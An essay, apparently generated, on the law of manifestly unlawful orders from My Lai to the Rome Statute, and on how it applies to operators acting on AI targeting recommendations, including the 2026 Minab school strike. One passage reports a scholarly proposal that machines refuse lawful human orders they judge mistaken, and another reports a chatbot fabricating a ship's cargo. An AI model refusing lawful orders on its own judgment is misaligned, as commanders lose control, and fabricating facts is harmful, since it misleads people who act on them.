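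A military court convicted Melinki and several of his men, and a military appeal court upheld its test for a manifestly unlawful order. Under this test, such an order has a warning flying above it "like a black flag". An order does not qualify if only a legal expert would notice that it is illegal. The illegality must be obvious from the order itself, "piercing the eye and revolting the heart", if the eye is not blind and the heart is not corrupt. The appeal court described the test as an appeal to the soldier's conscience.

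The judges at Leipzig had asked what everyone knew about the law. The Israeli court went further and also asked how a decent person would feel. Although it took a severe view of the order, the punishment was not severe, and all the convicted men were free by 1960.

### My Lai and the man of ordinary sense

On March 16, 1968, an American company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight an enemy battalion. Lieutenant William Calley's platoon found only unarmed men, women and children. Calley and a private, Paul Meadlo, shot a group of 30 to 40 at a collection point, then fired into a ditch holding perhaps 75 to 100 more. Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered him over the radio to "waste them". Medina denied it. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people.

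Calley appealed, partly over the trial judge's jury instructions on the superior orders defence. The judge had borrowed the Einsatzgruppen tribunal's remark that a soldier is a reasoning agent, and told the jury that Calley was liable if he actually knew the order was unlawful or if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Calley's lawyers wanted the second test to refer to a person of "the commonest understanding" instead. This would protect a soldier who was too slow or badly trained to recognise an unlawful order that an average soldier would recognise.

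Judge Quinn's lead opinion in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973) upheld the conviction. Quinn accepted that a soldier in combat cannot be expected to make "a refined legal judgment" on a disputed question. But the illegality of killing captives was not disputed, because American law had treated it as murder for a hundred years. The trial judge's choice of wording made no difference, since even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have to be presumed to know that he could not kill these people.

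Chief Judge Darden, dissenting in *United States v. Calley*, thought the ordinary-sense test was too strict for combat because it allowed a jury to convict a soldier of a grave crime for what amounted to simple negligence, after the army had trained him to obey without question. Darden would have required the jury to find that almost every member of the armed forces would have recognised the illegality immediately, and that the accused himself should have done so, given his age, rank, intelligence, experience and training. He wanted a rehearing so that a jury, not the appeal judges, would decide whether Calley met that standard. The third judge, Duncan, voted to uphold the conviction and preferred to leave any new standard to the legislature, or to a case in which the old one had done harm.

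Darden's test would probably have mattered more to a private like Meadlo than to Calley, an officer who admitted knowing that soldiers had to treat prisoners with respect. Calley also knew that his unit normally questioned villagers and released those who could account for themselves. The army paroled him in 1974, after about three years mostly under house arrest.

### Finta and the Rome Statute

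In 1994 the Supreme Court of Canada combined several of these ideas in the case of Imre Finta, a former captain in the Hungarian gendarmerie. Prosecutors accused him of helping to deport 8,617 Jews from the city of Szeged in 1944. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal four to three. Justice Peter Cory wrote for the majority that an order is manifestly unlawful if it offends the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person and is obviously and flagrantly wrong. Someone who obeys such an order still has a defence if threats left him no moral choice.

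The majority also thought the jury could consider how Hungary's government and newspapers had portrayed Jews as a wartime danger. Any test of obviousness has a serious weakness here, because persecution looks less obviously criminal to someone whose government and neighbours all approve of it, which is when soldiers most need to refuse.

Four years later, the countries that set up the International Criminal Court wrote a version of the rule into Article 33 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. An order does not excuse a crime unless the accused meets all of these conditions:

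1. He was under a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question. A suggestion from a fellow officer would not be enough.
2. He did not know that the order was unlawful. A military lawyer who spotted the breach could not plead that an ordinary soldier would have missed it.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier who honestly believed that he could shoot prisoners would fail here, however sincere he was.

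Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence applies mainly to war crimes, and only when the order was not obviously unlawful. Lawyers still debate whether it could apply to the crime of aggression, over which the court gained jurisdiction later.

### Which rule is customary law?

Article 33 is more lenient than the Nuremberg Charter. Customary international law, which comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it, applies even to countries that have not joined the treaty. Bassok notes that scholars disagree about what customary law says on obedience to orders. Paola Gaeta argues that it never accepts obedience as a defence, so Article 33 departed from it. Mark Osiel reads the law of most states as excusing a soldier who obeys an illegal order unless the illegality was thoroughly obvious, though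 he concedes that international law is not fully settled.

Gaeta can cite the statutes of the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which repeat Article 8 almost word for word. So do the statutes of several tribunals created after the Rome Statute, including those for Sierra Leone and Lebanon. Osiel's support comes from national law, which now usually applies the manifest illegality test.

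The tribunals' practice is weaker evidence for Gaeta's view than it looks. They mostly tried senior people for the gravest crimes and would nearly always have convicted them under either rule, so their statutes are little guide to how the law treats a corporal who followed an order that was unlawful but not obviously so. Takemura concludes that customary law does not seem to cover that case. The law is much clearer on obvious crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order as a rule of customary law, and both camps agree that obeying one is no defence.

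### Obvious to reason or repulsive to conscience

Bassok argues that courts and scholars have confused two tests for manifest illegality. Under the first, an order is manifestly illegal if a reasonable soldier who thought about it would conclude that it was clearly illegal. Under the second, it is manifestly illegal if a reasonable soldier would find it morally repulsive before reasoning about it.

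Orders to commit atrocities are usually manifestly unlawful on both readings, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Bassok gives the example of a major who tells his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour to get back to base in time for a routine activity. Speeding is obviously illegal, so on the first reading the order is manifestly unlawful and the driver should refuse. But speeding by ten miles an hour is not morally revolting, so on the second reading he should obey.

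An order can also repel a soldier without being clearly illegal. Between 2002 and 2005, and possibly earlier, Israeli soldiers asked Palestinian residents to approach a neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out. A soldier might well feel revulsion at risking a bystander's life like this. Yet the army's lawyers had approved the practice, so the order was not clearly illegal until the Supreme Court ruled against it. Bassok thinks such legal clearance is making the repulsion test obsolete.

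The speeding example suggests that obvious illegality alone is too broad a test, since an army would gain little from drivers who refuse to speed. Revulsion alone is also unreliable. Bassok cites the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers who could not shoot an enemy in their sights because he was bathing or smoking a cigarette. The law of war allowed them to fire, but they refused on moral grounds, as in the example of the sleeping conscripts. A court could not call the order to shoot manifestly unlawful just because some soldiers recoiled from it. Justice Cory's wording in Finta may be the most sensible, because it seems to require both that the order offends the conscience and that it is obviously wrong.

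### Between lawful and manifestly unlawful

Many unlawful orders are not obviously unlawful. A soldier who receives one is in a peculiar legal position:

| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | He commits no crime | He can be punished |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | He is usually excused if he did not know | He risks punishment unless he can show that it was unlawful |
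| Manifestly unlawful | He is liable for the crime | He has done his duty |

In the middle row, obeying is much safer for the soldier but no safer for the victims, who die whether or not the illegality was easy to see.

American military courts presume that orders are lawful, which makes refusing one riskier. At the time of Calley's case, Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* explained that a soldier who refused an order had to prove at his court-martial that it was illegal, and rarely succeeded. In the 1990s, Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia, arguing that both the uniform and the mission were illegal. A court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge, and his appeals failed.

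*Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) describes a clearer procedure in Italy. A soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules must tell the superior why. If the superior confirms the order, the soldier must carry it out and is not liable if it turns out to have been unlawful. Disobedience on duty can bring six months to a year in military prison. None of this applies to a manifestly criminal order, which the soldier must refuse and report. Some doubt remains about orders that are criminal but not obviously so, and a soldier who realises he is committing a crime is still liable for it.

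The Italian rule at least makes the superior consider the objection and take responsibility for the answer. That could work well for an operator who has spotted something the superior missed, but it works less well if the superior already knows the order is unlawful and doesn't care.

There are good reasons not to let soldiers refuse an order whenever they have doubts. The superior often knows more about the situation, and there may be no time to argue. Colangelo warns that the structure of command would break down if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel* summarises a deeper reason given by the philosopher Joseph Raz. An order is supposed to replace the soldier's own weighing of the arguments, so letting him weigh them all again before acting would reduce the order to advice.

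The duty to refuse therefore covers very little of what a targeting officer does. Osiel holds that an order is not manifestly illegal if a soldier has to judge the situation to see what is wrong with it. Deciding whether a strike would do excessive harm to civilians nearly always takes such judgment. In May 2023, an Israeli airstrike on three commanders of the militant group Islamic Jihad also killed ten civilians, three of them children. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, wrote that the order had a black flag over it, because the commanders knew that about ten civilians would die. Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, replied that pilots do not know everything that goes into such a decision and should rely on the chain of command. Bachar may still be right that the strike was unlawful, but when two people with that much experience disagree, it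 is hard to say that any pilot should have seen the answer at once.

An operator who refuses at an earlier stage may have even less protection. In January 2003, the day after a bombing in Tel Aviv killed 23 people, an Israeli intelligence officer was supposed to send information for a retaliatory helicopter attack. He was ordered to report when people were entering a building, and the orders said the aim was to cause as many casualties as possible. He judged this manifestly illegal and did not send the information, so the army cancelled the attack. Bassok recounts that the army moved him to an administrative job. The head of his unit then told its members that none of them could refuse an order as illegal, because intelligence staff were not directly involved in hurting Palestinians. That argument is poor because the attack could not go ahead without the officer's information.

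### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video in which they told American troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. The video was mostly right about the law in general, but the members did not name any particular order, so a soldier who watched it would still not know which orders to refuse.

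That September, American forces began attacking vessels in the Caribbean that the government said were smuggling drugs. In the first attack, on September 2, a second strike killed two men who had survived the initial strike. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The administration maintained that the second strike was lawful and aimed at the boat. If the men were helpless and the strike was aimed at them, it is hard to distinguish from the Llandovery Castle case.

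For most of the other operations, the objection was that the government had no right to use force in the first place. Ellen Nohle, in *Reforming Military Obedience*, lists the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and the use of troops in American cities. A soldier may refuse to shoot a prisoner, but American courts do not let him refuse to deploy on the grounds that the war breaches the ban on aggression or that Congress never approved it. Nohle notes that Trump's threats to take over Greenland raised the possibility that American soldiers would have a legal duty to invade an ally.

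Nohle considers this lopsided because the law punishes soldiers for doing wrong but gives them no matching right to do what is right. She proposes a right to refuse any order that a soldier honestly and reasonably believes exceeds the government's legal powers. Courts would rule on disputes. Takemura similarly proposes that if the superior orders defence is to stay narrow, the law should do more to protect conscientious objection to particular wars.

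One objection is that armies would fall apart if soldiers had a legal right to refuse. Nohle answers that soldiers fight mainly out of loyalty to one another, and that people tend to obey too much even when no law compels them, as obedience experiments help to show. This is persuasive about orders to kill, because a wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrongful killing. It is less persuasive about whole wars. Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether a president needs approval from Congress for a given operation, so many soldiers could reasonably believe either answer, and half of a unit could end up with a legal right to stay at home.

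A more modest reform would keep the duty to obey in doubtful cases but stop punishing reasonable refusals of orders to use lethal force. The presumption of lawfulness resembles an AI system's high confidence score, since most orders are lawful and a soldier who suspects otherwise will often be wrong. But a well-calibrated score falls when the evidence gets worse, while the presumption applies equally to a commander with a record of unlawful orders and one with a clean record.

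### Who refused, and why they could

Police carried out a massacre in only one of the eight villages under Melinki's command. Some officers changed his order before the curfew began, and others disobeyed it when the villagers appeared. Bassok describes two who disobeyed. Sergeant Lampert, the senior commander in Kafr Bara, passed the order on to his men but then let a fourteen-year-old with his sheep and an old man with a wagon go home. At Jaljulia, Captain Levi told his company about the order and encouraged them to disobey it. He testified that it had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room, but was much harder when he saw the people.

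Bassok concludes from such cases that many soldiers refuse because they see the victims directly. The court believed Lampert's account, but one judge dissented and attributed the lack of killing in the other villages to circumstances such as better roads and a more obedient population. Bassok also does not stress that Lampert and Levi were each in charge at the scene, so they could spare people without first defying a superior in person.

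At My Lai, Private James Dursi refused Calley's direct order to fire into the ditch, and Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. Meadlo was at the same ditch and fired. All three could see the villagers, so sight alone can't explain why only two refused. The court did not give a reason in its opinion.

The most effective resistance came from Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the bodies from the air. He landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. He then reported the killings, which helped end them. Thompson had not received Calley's order and did not answer to him. He also had two armed crewmen, a radio and other helicopters to call on, whereas Dursi could do little more than refuse to fire.

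## Does the test for unlawful orders work for a machine's recommendation?

The law of unlawful orders grew out of cases like My Lai, where a superior gave the order and the soldiers could see the victims. An operator reading a recommendation on a screen may have no order from a superior and may not see the people affected. The simplest case to start with is one where nobody has ordered the operator to act.

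### When there is only a recommendation

Article 33 of the Rome Statute lets a soldier plead superior orders only if a superior gave the order and he had a legal duty to obey it. Software is not a superior, and its recommendations create no legal duty to obey, so in law an operator who bombs a school because a system recommended it has made his own decision. He has less protection than a private whose captain told him to fire, even if he felt nearly as much pressure.

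The operator is also much freer to refuse a recommendation than a soldier is to refuse an order. A soldier must obey an order unless it is manifestly illegal, in which case he must disobey it. The operator has no duty to obey a recommendation, so he can reject it because the evidence is thin, or because the strike looks lawful but unwise, without showing that it is manifestly illegal. His superiors can still discipline him for doing his job badly, for example if he ignores a warning of an incoming missile without a good reason.

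In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider a future in which machines could join the chain of command. They mainly propose that a sufficiently advanced machine should be able to refuse a human's order. It would keep rechecking the target and the expected civilian harm, and would look for human failings such as revenge or self-preservation. If it found human error, it would reject the order, even if the order was lawful.

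Grimal and Pollard's proposal would give machines more freedom to refuse orders than most soldiers have. They note that an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German law also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of use to the service. They compare their proposal to the anti-stall systems that correct pilots' mistakes, but concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. Someone would need the power to overrule a machine that wrongly refused, and that person would face the same problem as today's operators.

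A more modest version of the idea would work with existing software. If a system warns that a target may be civilian, rules could require the operator to check before going ahead, but not to accept that the warning is right. A false warning would then only cause a delay while the operator checks.

### When a commander orders staff to follow the system

Once a commander orders staff to act on the system's output, an operator who does so is obeying a person and can plead superior orders. A general might, for example, order units to strike anything scored above 0.9.

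In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro asks what an Australian soldier should do in this position. Australian military law protects someone who obeys an unlawful order if he did not know, and "could not reasonably be expected to have known", that it was unlawful. As worded, this is stricter than a manifest illegality test, because a soldier might reasonably be expected to discover unlawfulness that was not obvious at first glance.

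Walker-Munro thinks the duty to disobey requires soldiers to be aware that an order might be unlawful and willing to ask about it. When an order is based on a machine's advice, they also need a way to check that advice before acting, such as viewing the site from the air or the ground. He accepts that people can trust a machine without understanding it, as airline passengers trust an autopilot. But he warns that past reliability is "no surety" for the future, and that blind reliance is more than likely to end in tragedy.

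The warning is too strong for any single decision, because an operator who blindly follows a system that is right 94% of the time will usually be fine, but it is much more plausible over hundreds of decisions. Walker-Munro also writes that the duty to disobey depends on a mistake of fact, not one of morality. If he means that moral disagreement alone does not justify disobedience, most courts would agree. But the classic cases involved no mistake of fact. The officers of U-86, for example, knew who was in the lifeboats.

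His advice to verify is sound but hard for a junior operator to follow. The commander at 02:47 could at least radio the partner's intelligence staff, but a sergeant who receives coordinates and a launch time may have no access to the images, the sources or anyone who has seen them. Telling him to validate the machine's advice makes sense only if his superiors have given him a way to do it.

The general's standing order may be easier to judge than any recommendation made under it. If he also told officers not to check the recommendations, any trained targeting officer would know that the order was illegal before the system picked a building, because the law requires checks. The same might be true if he set a very low threshold. An order to strike everything scored above 0.5 could mean hitting nearly one wrong building for every right one. At some point a threshold is low enough to make the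 order manifestly unlawful, although the law does not give a number. An officer therefore has a better legal argument for objecting to the threshold when the general announces it than for objecting later to a particular building on the list.

### Mistakes that make an unlawful strike look lawful

Few commanders would give an order as crude as that. The more common problem is an order that sounds lawful because it states something false. A soldier told to shoot prisoners can tell from the order itself that it is criminal. But an order to strike a Revolutionary Guard barracks at certain coordinates sounds like a normal act of war, and if the building is really a school, the soldier can't tell that from the order.

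An operator who receives a recommendation based on a machine's factual error is more like Karl Neumann than the officers of U-86. The Leipzig court acquitted Neumann because he had trusted his superiors' claims about Allied hospital ships. The operator may have less reason to be suspicious than Neumann did, since software has no obvious motive to lie.

Barakat, the Syrian who lost an arm when American forces attacked his vehicle in 2019, may have been the victim of such an error. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that when the software detected the vehicle, most American surveillance was watching al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. Even if the men in the vehicle were farm labourers, an order to fire on an enemy vehicle approaching a raid would not have looked criminal to a helicopter crew. The Pentagon opened a second review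 after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results.

Another error came to light in September 2026. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that an American special operations analyst used a chatbot, which fabricated a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. A sailor in the boarding party would have had no reason to think the order to board was unlawful.

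The manifest illegality test was not designed to catch these mistakes. It defines what soldiers must not do given the facts they know, but not how sure they must be of the facts.

### Does a high score work like a lawyer's approval?

An expert's approval can make an order harder to refuse, as Israel's "early warning procedure" shows. Under this procedure, which the army used hundreds of times, soldiers sent Palestinians to a wanted neighbour's door. Bassok imagines a junior officer who objects to putting a bystander in danger. His superior replies that the army's lawyers have approved the procedure.

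That answer carried legal weight because, under the army's regulations and Supreme Court rulings, military lawyers' opinions were the authoritative reading of the law for all military personnel. The Attorney General had also approved the procedure. Bassok argues that legal clearance makes an order look lawful on its face and encourages soldiers to leave the moral question to the lawyers as well.

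A confidence score lacks the authority of advice from the commander's legal officer that a strike would be lawful. That advice at least answers the legal question, whereas a score of 0.94 concerns a factual one, so an operator with better evidence can reject the score without contradicting any lawyer.

A high score can, though, influence the legal advice. A legal officer with thirty seconds to respond will usually have to take the facts as given. If the screen shows a headquarters with a score of 0.94, the officer will advise that headquarters are lawful targets. The commander then has a high score and a lawyer's approval, which feel like two separate reasons to go ahead even though the lawyer relied on the system. The system may in turn have relied on an old database entry, and if that entry is wrong, neither the score nor the approval is a good reason to go ahead.

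A score can also hide more than a lawyer's approval does. The Israeli officer could still react to the sight of the neighbour walking towards the house, but an operator looking at a mislabelled roof sees nothing that would disturb a decent person.

### Checking the target and resolving doubt

Other rules do deal with errors of fact. The most important is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though both duties are also part of customary law.

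This rule suits an AI system's recommendation much better than the black flag test because it applies before anyone notices anything wrong. An operator who has the time and means to check breaks the rule by not checking, even if the strike looks ordinary.

Much depends on the word "feasible", which many states read as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander whose troops are under fire may have time for one radio call, while a planner choosing fixed targets weeks ahead can get new photographs. Faster software should not weaken the duty. If a system produces in minutes a list that used to take hours, staff could spend the time saved on checking. If their commander demands a longer list instead, he is partly responsible for the lack of time.

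Article 50 of the treaty also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as homes, places of worship and schools. The Pentagon long denied that customary law included such a presumption. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

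Neither article states how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, a score of 0.94 would rule out the strike, and so would 0.999. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. The judges who tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, asked instead whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was military. A commander could meet that standard with a well-tested score of 0.94 and no contrary evidence, but probably not after learning about the bicycles outside.

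The doubt rule can also fail when a system's data are wrong, because the presumption about schools helps only if somebody suspects that the building is a school. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the screen shows a barracks and the operator feels no doubt. Protecting the school then depends mostly on the duty to verify.

### Rendulic and the reasonable commander

Not everyone involved in a mistake that kills civilians is guilty of a crime. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses someone if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A person who bombs a school because he honestly believes it is a barracks has not intentionally attacked a school, even if he was careless. He may still face discipline or a lawsuit. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was stricter and accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

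Judges must also decide which facts to hold against a commander. The leading case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944 with Soviet forces behind him. He expected them to pursue him, so he ordered his troops to remove the people of Finnmark and destroy their homes, leaving nothing for the Soviets to use. The pursuit never came. In 1948, American judges at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge, although they thought in hindsight that the destruction had been unnecessary. They judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time, and held that an honest conclusion on those facts was not a crime even if it was wrong.

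Later courts and military manuals developed this into the reasonable commander standard, under which judges consider what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The standard requires more than sincere belief. In Galić's case, the judges imagined a reasonably well-informed person making reasonable use of the available information. An operator who ignores a warning that the data are eight years old is not making reasonable use of it, even if he honestly believes the label.

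For an operator, the situation "as it appeared at the time" is largely what the screen displays. A high score could therefore help him in court, especially if the system had a good record in similar conditions. But it would also help the institution that designed the screen. If the display omits the age of the images, the operator has an excuse because his employer kept that fact from him.

Deciding what information was "available" is harder when it is scattered across a large organisation. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. They were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency nearby, and the databases meant to prevent such a mistake still had the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also advised against charging senior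 leaders, because another agency had given them false information. Both conclusions are understandable, but together they meant no one answered to the tribunal for a mistake that better records would have prevented.

### Why proportionality is not a number

Even with the facts right, an operator has to decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that no one can reduce this proportionality judgment to a number, because harm and advantage have no common unit. In her view, a human commander has to make a qualitative judgment in context. She worries that the fast, precise figures from decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat it as a calculation.

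During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill about 30 civilians or more. That threshold determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one empty truck would have been plainly disproportionate, even though it was under the threshold.

Commanders still need estimates, because a commander who believes that five people live in a building when fifty do will judge badly, however carefully he thinks. Dorsey's argument is persuasive against software that decides whether harm is excessive, but much less so against software that helps count the people inside.

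Such an estimate also depends on whether the system identified the building correctly. If the record wrongly lists it as a barracks, the expected number of civilian deaths may be close to zero, and the strike will look both lawful and proportionate.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children, and at least 95 were wounded. Iranian figures are higher, and there is no final count. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

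An official told Michigan Public (2026) that an early American assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation followed in March. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation's findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what is public about the cause comes from unnamed officials and journalists' analysis of satellite images.

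American databases had listed the site as military for years. But Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared on Google Maps. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* recounts that Reuters found a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the girls.

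One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators considered the missed note and the unconnected systems the two central failures.

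In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence because they wanted "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

The role of AI is in dispute. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed human error. It explained that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site the military had already identified. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September described a larger role for the software. They said staff had entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had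 expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why.

Palantir, which builds Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and the feature has reportedly found some. The Decoder notes that Claude, then part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that Claude picked the school.

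These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because both people and the AI contributed to the error getting through. The false label came from a human-run database, so the sources who blamed people were right about where the error began. Maven then turned an old record into a current recommendation, and some of its users seem to have taken this as a sign that someone or something had checked the record.

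In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The mission also found, in a passage Torpey quotes, that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the report. President Trump had blamed Iran in March, and later said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

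### Who had grounds to refuse?

The manifest illegality test would not have stopped anyone who believed the target record from carrying out the Minab strike. An order to hit a Revolutionary Guard facility on the first day of a war is not manifestly unlawful. Some critics think the war itself was unlawful, but that objection applied equally to every target on the list. The sailors who launched the missiles probably had coordinates and a time, and no way of knowing that children were at the target.

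The duty to verify gives a very different result, because several people earlier in the process could have checked the site. It was a fixed building that had been in the databases for years, and the United States chose when the war began, so nobody had only ninety seconds to check. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and later evidence has strengthened that conclusion.

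The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 had the best information, but there was no strike to refuse. The planners who could have refused the strike did not have the analyst's note. Even without it, a recent satellite image or an online search would have given them strong reason to doubt the record, and the treaty's presumption in favour of schools would then have applied.

If CNN's sources are right, whoever bypassed the warnings had the clearest grounds to stop. A warning that intelligence is out of date justified keeping the site off the list until someone had checked it, but not removing it permanently, because such a warning does not show that a building is a school. In terms of the threshold formula, a delay would have done little harm unless the compound was urgent, while a mistake could kill a school full of children.

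The case against Maven's users is less certain because the two accounts of the warnings do not fit together well. In one, officials ignored alerts. In the other, users relied on Maven to raise an alert and it never did. Both could be true if they concern different people or different software. The Pentagon's report could settle the matter. The answer makes a large difference to the individuals, because someone who dismissed a warning knew there was a risk, while someone who wrongly trusted Maven to warn them was careless.

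Senior commanders could have foreseen that there would be mistakes without knowing anything about Minab. Even if 99% of the records behind the first day's 1,000 or so targets were correct, about ten sites would be wrong. If checking each site with a fresh image and an online search took half an hour, the whole list would take 500 hours, or about a week for twelve people. But at Central Command, which ran the war, the team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, who would have needed about twelve weeks. According to Torpey, no member of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the school site before the missiles were launched.

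A commander in that position had good reason to refuse to approve unchecked targets, though he did not have to refuse the war plan. The pace also seems to have been a choice. O'Connor reports that by July the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Many of the less urgent sites could presumably have waited a few days for a check.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies what militaries already do, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that after the Minab strike, analysts finished the first two stages of the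 damage assessment within a week, but leaders put off ordering the third, a standard review of the intelligence, for months.

The UN mission found that "the United States" had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. A state can be responsible for what its agencies collectively knew, but a criminal case would be harder to make because a court can convict only a person, and the knowledge was spread among people who may never have spoken to each other. A prosecutor would need to show that one of them knew the record was unreliable, had the power to hold the strike, and let it go ahead.

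## How often do people follow wrong AI advice and reject right advice?

Some of Maven's users seem to have relied on it to warn them about stale records, so they saw no reason to doubt the record for the school in Minab. Psychologists call this form of automation bias an omission error, and following wrong advice a commission error. Researchers first studied both errors in cockpits.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, the aid announced these events and told them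 what to press. Of 100 events, it missed six and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they should have trusted the instruments whenever the aid contradicted them.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%.

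Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said results like these should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. Removing it would have eliminated the automation bias but increased the total number of mistakes.

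A reliable aid's rare errors may also be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

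A less accurate system is not necessarily safer. Suppose an operator follows 65% of the wrong recommendations from a system that is right 94% of the time, but only 40% of those from a system that is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 recommendations, she will act on about four wrong ones from the better system and eight from the worse one. Also, Lyell and Coiera's comparison was between constant and varying accuracy, so people may stay alert because they see the system fail now and then.

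### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare in which a robot gave participants random advice. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

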